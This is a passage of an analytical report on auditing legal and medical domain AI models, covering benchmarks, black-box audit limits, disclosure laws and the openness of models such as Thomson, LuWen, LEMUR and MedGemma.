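A newer Vals AI test is closer to what a tenant without a lawyer needs. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported in November 2026 on 23 AI systems and 252 scenarios developed with legal-aid experts. The systems met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a suitable local service. None reached the overall score of 80% that Vals AI set for a dependable first contact. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and it may describe a problem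 more clearly than a worried tenant would.

Vendors also continue to test their own models. Thomson Reuters (2026) compared its model, Thomson, with leading general models on 53 legal questions. Its in-house experts wrote the questions, and judge models scored the answers. Fifty-three questions are far too few to detect a rise from 10% to 15% in how often a model gives an unwanted answer.

### When questions and answers are not enough

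Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than black-box access. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and the choice of questions affects the result. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying problem. With only black-box access, the auditor also can't examine a filter on the answers separately from the model behind it.

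If 680 independent prompts produce no unwanted answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. For a product that answers a million questions a month, that would mean more than 4,000 unwanted answers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Such access also works for any kind of model and carries less risk than handing over the weights. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

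The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. An auditor with only a user account can show that an assistant treats landlords and tenants differently, but not that a rare failure never happens or that a particular set of leases caused the difference. Showing the difference is often enough to make the vendor investigate, and the vendor already has the access needed to find the cause.

### What the law makes companies disclose

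Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Under the Commission's template, providers must list the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites. For text licensed from rights holders, they have to disclose little more than whether such licences exist and what type of content they cover. An auditor might learn that a model was trained on licensed text, but not that the text included landlords' leases.

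A company that adapts someone else's model may not owe a summary at all. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it becomes a provider if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The usual estimate is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so Thomson's continued pre-training took about:

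6 × 17 billion × 200 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3, an earlier model. If it used as many for Qwen3.5, the original training took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold of one third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Thomson's continued pre-training would be about one-sixtieth of that threshold.

If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a much lower threshold instead. For a model like this, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. Thomson's continued pre-training is below that too, but preference training and reinforcement learning also count towards the total. The training after the political re-alignment took almost 88,000 hours of chip time. If the Nvidia B200 chips that Chen and colleagues used ran at only 5% of their peak speed, that would be about 3.6 × 10²² operations, just over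 the lower threshold.

Anyone can make a rough estimate for Qwen, so the higher threshold seems to apply, and Thomson Reuters probably doesn't have to provide the summary. If it did, it would have to describe only the data it added. Alibaba must provide a summary for Qwen if it offers the model in the EU, because the exemptions for open models don't cover this duty.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is more likely to apply to domain models. It covers companies that substantially modify a generative AI system, including by fine-tuning, and offer it to the public. They must post a summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the company bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted text or personal information. An auditor could learn from this which publisher's text a model had trained on, but not how often each kind of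 lease appeared.

It is unclear whether a product that only law firms can buy is available to "the public". The law also exempts systems made for a hospital's medical staff, which include many clinical models. The AI company xAI challenged the law, partly to protect its trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

Under American rules on clinical decision-support software, information goes mainly to the doctor. Such software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration suggests that developers describe the data and logic behind the software, but the guidance isn't binding. A separate federal rule from 2023 required developers of certified health-record systems to give users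 details of their predictive tools, including the training data and any tests for fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement, so auditors can't rely on it.

None of these laws gives an independent researcher a right to test a model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

### Contracts, secrets and patients

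Contracts are often the first obstacle to a test. LexisNexis's terms prohibit customers from using software to send it questions, which is one reason Magesh and colleagues tested only 202 questions. Some software licences also forbid customers to publish test results. In 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled that researchers who break a website's terms to test for discrimination do not commit a crime under the federal hacking law. A vendor can still close their accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Losing access would be a serious problem for a law school that depends on Westlaw for teaching.

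Trade secrecy protects much of what an auditor would need to find the cause of a model's behaviour. A company has good reason to hide its data mixtures, filters and rubrics from competitors, because these cost a lot to develop. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement could still read the rubrics and publish only the findings, as long as the company can't veto them.

Clinical audits also have to protect patients. The most realistic test uses real notes, but removing names doesn't always make patients unrecognisable. Researchers who want to use MIMIC, a collection of American hospital records, must complete training and promise not to share the data. Pasting a note into a commercial chatbot could break that promise. Invented cases avoid the problem, but they may lack the wording that expresses doubt, which makes real notes useful for detecting bias. The alternative is to run the model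 on real notes inside the hospital's own secure system.

Secure research access could deal with several of these obstacles. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. They also suggest secure rooms for especially sensitive work, and legal safeguards modelled on those in industries that already have outside auditors.

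The EU already requires the largest online platforms to give approved researchers access to internal data for studies of certain risks. That requirement doesn't cover a publisher's AI legal assistant. If it did, an auditor could use the publisher's own computers to count pro-landlord and pro-tenant leases, and take away only the totals.

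## Open and proprietary domain models compared

People who call a domain model open may mean that its developer publishes the weights, training data or rubrics, explains the training recipe, or licenses others to use and change the model. Many developers do only one or two of these.

Each part helps answer a different question about the air-conditioning clause. With the weights, a tenants' group could ask the model for the clause without the product's library or instructions affecting the answer. The data would let the group count the leases that favour landlords, and the recipe would show how often the developer repeated them in training. The rubrics would show how graders scored a clause that cut the rent. The licence determines whether the group may train a corrected version.

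| Model | Weights | Data | Recipe | Rubrics | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson-1.0-Large | Closed | Closed, described in outline | Published in detail | Partly described | No separate licence on sale |
| Thomson-1.0-Small | Open | Closed, described in outline | Published in detail | Partly described | Non-commercial academic use |
| LuWen (Chinese law) | Open | Mostly private legal examples | Published in outline | Test criteria only | None given in its report |
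| LEMUR (search of EU law) | Anyone can retrain them in hours | Published | Published with code | None needed | EU lets anyone reuse its laws |
| MedGemma 1.5 (medicine) | Open | Partly public | Published | None published | Google's terms, with limits on clinical use |
| Curiosity (health records) | Closed | Closed | Methods paper | None needed | Approved researchers at member health systems |

*LEMUR* (Baba Ahmadi, Strich and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to being open in all five ways. It publishes the code and data for models trained to find EU environmental laws. But these models only find documents and don't answer questions about them.

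Wu and colleagues call LuWen open-source, yet they kept much of its data private. Of the 30,000 legal examples used for fine-tuning, they list 4,000 as public, 7,000 as a mixture and 19,000 as private. Someone who downloads LuWen therefore can't read most of the legal answers it learned to imitate. BloombergGPT was an earlier case of partial openness, since only its recipe was published in 2023.

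Google offers MedGemma 1.5 in one size, 4 billion parameters, alongside larger models from the first version. *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) presents the models as starting points for developers to adapt. According to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*, anyone who uses the weights to diagnose or treat patients directly needs medical device approval, and developers must pass this restriction on to others. The restriction protects patients, but the usual definition of open-source software doesn't allow limits on what people use it for.

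Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for their records, built the Curiosity model from records that those hospitals pool in a database named Cosmos. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes the method. The model predicts the next events in a patient's history, such as a diagnosis or a prescription, and it needs no rubric because its predictions can be checked against the rest of the record. Epic's *About Cosmos* states that access to the data "cannot be purchased" and is open only to approved people at participating organisations. These terms make Cosmos more exclusive than most licensed archives.

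### What Thomson Reuters has released

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters promised a small open-weight version of Thomson and a portal where outside developers could use the model directly. It has released the weights of the small version, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which showed 2,286 downloads in a month.

The licence is less clear. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM Trained on Westlaw* (2026) reported that it would be a non-commercial academic licence. *Thomson Reuters Releases Thomson-1.0-Small, a Specialized Law and Tax LLM*, from the anonymous site Daily News, identifies it as PolyForm Strict 1.0.0, though this is weak evidence. PolyForm Strict allows non-commercial use but forbids changing the work or passing it on. If that is the licence, a law school could test the model but couldn't retrain it on tenants' leases or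 share a corrected copy.

The portal does not appear to have opened to the public yet. Hron demonstrated an early version in August and told LawNext that it was "still very early". In September, Thomson Reuters told customers on its product page, *Meet Thomson*, that they could not buy or use the model on its own. In its quarterly results of 3 November, Thomson Reuters (2026) mentioned only continuing talks with customers about commercial opportunities.

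Some academics have had access to Thomson, and The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* describes comments from the two whom the company quoted. Jonathan Choi asked Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude questions from his corporate tax class. All three answered correctly, but he preferred Thomson, partly because it linked to treatises. Samuel Dahan found Thomson's citations "generally competitive" with those of leading models. Neither comment addresses whether the model favours one side.

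The small release lets outsiders investigate that question. They can give the same request to Thomson-1.0-Small and to Qwen3.6-35B, the model it came from, without a library attached. They can also download Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Snowdon1.0-Small*, a version with adjusted political values and no training on the archive, under a licence that allows changes and commercial use. It is slightly older than the version that became Thomson, so the comparison isn't exact. If only Thomson's answer favoured the landlord's clause, the later training would be the likely cause. The test couldn't separate the effect of the leases from that of the graders, because Thomson Reuters hasn't released a version saved between those stages.

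### Scores on the same tests

Chen and colleagues tested the large Thomson model and several rivals under the same conditions. Two of the rivals, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, are general open-weight models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot.

| Test | Thomson | Qwen3.5-397B (its base) | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal average | 78.4 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
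| Multi-step legal tasks (Harvey) | 85.7 | 70.6 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 86.9 |
| Understanding contracts | 71.0 | 68.4 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 74.4 |
| Tax average | 85.1 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Coding | 39.9 | 43.9 | 56.0 | 66.8 | 57.4 |

Thomson's legal average is about five points higher than its base model's. Its leads over Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 are too small to mean much. GLM-5.2 came out in June, two months before Thomson, and its developer presumably had no licence to train on Westlaw or Practical Law. In tax, where Thomson Reuters owns the Checkpoint archive, Kimi K3 did better than Thomson.

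Most of the improvement was in using tools and handling documents. Snowdon, the version before training on the archive, scored 72.7 on the legal average. Almost 85% of the gain from Snowdon to Thomson came from three of the ten tests: Harvey's multi-step tasks, long research reports and document processing. Some of this gain was recovery, because adjusting Qwen's political values had lowered its scores on all three. Thomson scored slightly lower than Snowdon on LegalBench and on understanding contracts, even though it had since trained on contracts and case law.

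The training also lowered some scores. Coding fell from 43.9 to 39.9, and Chen and colleagues call it the only area with mild forgetting. But their results also show factuality falling from 76.2 to 73.7 and robustness from 66.7 to 60.3. The general average rose from 73.5 to 76.7, mostly because the score for long documents rose from 53.0 to 75.3. Snowdon had already reached 74.6 on that test, so the archive can't explain the increase.

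The small model's results are similar. Thomson Reuters reports a legal average of 75.2 for it, compared with 72.7 for its base model. It did better than the base on American bar exam questions (83.4 against 80.1) but worse on LEXam, a set of law school exam questions (72.2 against 75.8). Gemma 4 31B, a general open-weight model from Google, beat it on both, with 88.8 and 87.4. Gemma's legal average was only 70.5, largely because it scored 34.2 on Harvey's tasks, where the Thomson Reuters model scored 73.4. Without that test, the averages would be 75.4 for the Thomson Reuters model and 74.5 for Gemma.

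#### How long the advantage lasts

Thomson's legal average is 5.7 points above Snowdon's, but the whole gap can't be attributed to the closed archive, because the training between the two also included general text, practice with tools and months of expert grading. Chen and colleagues estimate that their whole process made up for as much as seven months of progress by the leading AI companies. An advantage of that size disappears within months unless the owner repeats the training on a newer base.

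Thomson already trails a general model on LegalBench. It scored 82.3 in Chen and colleagues' tests, about six points below Claude Fable 5's score on Vals AI's October leaderboard. The two tests were set up differently, which may explain part of the gap.

Kardos-Nyheim (2026) argues in *How we built Thomson* that the model is weaker in areas where the company hasn't yet used the relevant content, since more than 90% of the archive is still unused. This explanation could be right, but the company chose the first tenth for its measured effect on performance. If it chose well, the next tenth will probably add less.

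The archive appears to help more when a model can search it while answering than when the model is trained on it. In an earlier test that LawNext describes, Thomson Reuters scored Thomson, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on legal research, first with web content only and then with the company's own. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that Thomson trailed both rivals on factuality by roughly 15 points with web content and narrowly led them with the company's content. Kardos-Nyheim cites a much wider lead on factuality, 0.83 against 0.65 and 0.68, but in that comparison only Thomson could search Westlaw and Practical Law. Owners could therefore give customers much of the archive's benefit by connecting it to a general model, as LexisNexis did for Harvey.

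### Open domain models and their rivals

Training an open-weight model on medical data can clearly improve it over the base model. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, 2025) reports improvements of 15.5% to 18.1% in classifying findings on chest X-rays, which general models are rarely trained to do. But greater skill doesn't guarantee steadier judgement. In Aljohani and colleagues' triage test, a larger MedGemma model reacted to patients' demographic details more often than a general open-weight model did.

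Independent results for open legal models are weaker. LegalOne-8B came last for legal reasoning on DLawBench. LegalOne-8B is much smaller than the leading general models, but a law firm has to choose among the same models.

Comparisons between open and proprietary models age quickly. Wu and colleagues published their report on LuWen in 2026, but they built the model on Baichuan-7B, from 2023, and compared it with models of that period, so a law office choosing a model today would learn little from how it scored against GPT-3.5. LuWen scored 84.0 for answering questions about statutes, while GPT-3.5 scored 38.0. On the Chinese judicial exam, LuWen got 18% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 22%.

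The Korean model LegalMidm offers better evidence of what professional training teaches. Jang and colleagues compared it with larger general models, measuring how much of each answer's wording matched a reference answer written with legal professionals and also using GPT-4o to judge the answers. For summaries of legal documents, LegalMidm scored 47.94 for matching wording and the best rival scored 32.37. GPT-4o's scores were 8.62 for LegalMidm and 8.64 for the best rival.

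LegalMidm had therefore learned to write summaries much more like the professionals', but the judge rated them no better than those of general models. The test and training examples came from the same collection, which would favour LegalMidm on wording. The model also answered 65% of multiple-choice legal questions correctly, against 45% for the best rival, so it had learned more than form. But an owner who judges a model by how closely its output resembles the owner's documents may mistake the profession's conventions for quality.

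### What open corpora contain

Developers without a licence can still train on a great deal of professional text:

| Corpus | Coverage | Cost and conditions | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselaw Access Project | Nearly 7 million published American court decisions, from colonial times to about 2020 | Free, with no limit on commercial use since 2024 | Most trial court rulings, recent cases, headnotes still in copyright |
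| CourtListener | More than 9 million court opinions, plus filings shared by users | Free to search and download; federal courts charge 10 cents a page for filings that nobody has shared | Many state court filings, sealed cases, most settlements |
| PubMed Central | More than 10 million biomedical articles | Free to read, but only some allow commercial reuse | Most articles in subscription journals, bedside guidance like UpToDate's |
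| MIMIC-IV | Records of about 365,000 patients at one Boston hospital | Free after training in research ethics and a signed agreement | Other hospitals, most care outside hospital |

The Caselaw Access Project began with a temporary form of exclusive access. Harvard's law library owned the books, and the start-up Ravel Law, which LexisNexis later bought, paid to scan them in return for commercial rights. For years, a member of the public could download only 500 cases a day from most states. The restrictions ended in 2024, and developers can now use the whole collection. Other owners could fund digitisation in the same way, by granting exclusive rights that expire.

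Privacy rules make MIMIC less open than it looks. Any qualified researcher can get access to the notes, but a model trained on them counts as sensitive too under MIMIC's terms, because it might reproduce them. Researchers are asked to share such a model only under the same agreement, not release it to the public. MIMIC is also much smaller than Cosmos, which *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* describes as holding the records of 300 million patients from 310 health systems, more than 800 times as many patients as MIMIC-IV. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic unveils AI model for clinical foresight*, Epic's model matched or beat most single-purpose models across 78 evaluations. Closed data probably brings its largest advantage in medicine, since nobody can assemble a substitute for these records from the web.

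Free text also takes work to prepare. Baba Ahmadi and colleagues collected 1,174 EU environmental acts in up to 25 languages, almost 25,000 documents in all, and used software to convert the official PDFs to plain text. They then compared the word counts with those of the EU's web versions. The similarity was above 95% for English, German and French, about 90% for Latvian and about 80% for Maltese, and lower for older documents. A model trained on the converted text would learn the same legal rights from a poorer copy in Maltese than in German.

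Legal publishers add material that open corpora mostly lack, such as recent headnotes, practice notes and services that track whether a case is still good law. After the Ross ruling, a rival has to write its own headnotes. Open corpora also lack labels showing which side a document favours. Listed American companies must file their most important contracts with the regulator, so the public can read thousands of commercial leases, but none has "pro-landlord" in its title. A model trained on these leases would have more trouble learning which side a clause favours than one trained on Practical Law's templates with their titles intact.

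Rubrics may be the hardest part to replace. Kardos-Nyheim writes that partner-level lawyers spent months on rubrics for hard research questions, where a good answer might have fifteen necessary parts and a weak but plausible one only nine. The company also wanted judgement that textbooks leave out. For example, an indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses, matters a great deal in most commercial contracts but seldom in a confidentiality agreement. A model trained only on legal doctrine may flag it as equally urgent in both. Public rubrics such as PRBench cover some of this. Thomson-1.0-Small scored 31.4 on PRBench's hard legal questions, against 26.9 for its base model.

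Neither kind of corpus records much of what editors do before they publish. Editors discard framings and reject cases, and Kardos-Nyheim describes this as expertise that "is almost never written down".

### The same norms in open text

Lawyers and doctors also write the text in open corpora, so a developer who avoids commercial data doesn't avoid professional norms. The Caselaw Access Project contains disputes that reached a published judgment, so, like Westlaw, it has few settled or obvious cases. The leases that listed companies file are also a biased sample, because the tenant is often a large company with its own lawyers. A model trained on them might suggest terms that a corner shop couldn't get.

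One of LuWen's training examples gives a prosecutor's accusation that a man bought other people's bank cards, followed by the question of what crimes the defendant committed. The approved answer names the offence, though with the word "allegedly". Wu and colleagues made examples like this from court judgments and used ChatGPT to write more than 100 variants of the question. A model trained on enough of them could learn, as a norm of criminal procedure, to treat the prosecutor's account as fact and to expect a crime. Readers can notice this only because the team published the example.

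LEMUR's search models learn a drafting convention. Each EU act opens with a block that gives its type, date, subject and legal basis. Baba Ahmadi and colleagues used that block as the search query and the rest of the act as the right answer. They consider this realistic, and it is for an official who already knows roughly which act to look for, but a member of the public worried about odd-smelling tap water would not search by legal basis. Like Ross's contractors, the team got its questions from text the profession had already written, which is much cheaper than collecting them from the public.

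With LEMUR, however, anyone who objects can change the queries and retrain the models. A consumer group, for example, could write queries in ordinary language and pair them with the same acts. Training the smallest model took 20 to 30 minutes per language, and training the largest took six to eight hours. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters can replace the questions behind the large Thomson model and retrain it.

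Open notes also let researchers trace bias to its source. ClinicalBERT learned from the open notes in MIMIC, so Soetan could check its predictions against them. If the notes had been closed, an auditor who found a bias in the model could only have guessed whether it came from the notes. Open notes do not in themselves reduce the bias, and checking for it still requires funding.

Retraining a full language model costs more, but a group of universities could afford it. Training Thomson-1.0-Small took 35,207 hours of chip time, or about $180,000 at the rate implied by the large model's final run. A group could apply Chen and colleagues' method to an open base model and open court opinions, then publish its rubrics. The resulting model would probably contain less knowledge of legal practice than Thomson, but tenants' lawyers could see how it was trained to favour a clause and propose a change.

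### What a closed model inherits from an open base

Thomson Reuters controls the archive, the rubrics and the finished model, but not the text used to train Qwen. Alibaba lets anyone download Qwen's weights but hasn't published that text. Chen and colleagues write that they checked the licences of all their own training data, but they can't check Alibaba's. If Qwen learned from pirated treatises, Thomson Reuters's model may have inherited the effects without the company knowing. Thomson Reuters also used open-weight models as judges, so another developer's preferences could have entered its model through the grading.

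An owner can correct only the inherited tendencies it thinks to look for. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London looked for political bias in Qwen, an obvious concern with a Chinese base model. Nobody has reported a similar search for a bias towards landlords or tenants. Chen and colleagues cite early research suggesting that some properties from a model's first training may resist later change. They point out that the research aimed to make safety features hard to remove, and they see little incentive for developers of open models to use similar methods on benign properties.

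Their main reply is that the dependence fades, because a company that has trained one model can build the next on its own version, and after a few rounds the original base should hardly matter. Thomson Reuters hasn't worked that way so far. Kardos-Nyheim writes that the company has changed the base model many times and will continue to do so, and Hron puts the number of changes at close to half a dozen. Each change brings better general skills and a new body of undisclosed text, so an audit of one version may not hold for the next, even if the archive and rubrics stay the same.

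The company could avoid the problem by starting from a base model whose training data is public. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the data and code for its OLMo models, and a group of Swiss universities did much the same for Apertus in 2025. These models are less capable than the best open-weight ones, so a publisher that switched would lose some performance, possibly more than the five points Thomson gained over Qwen. A publisher whose customers compare products by test scores would have little reason to switch.
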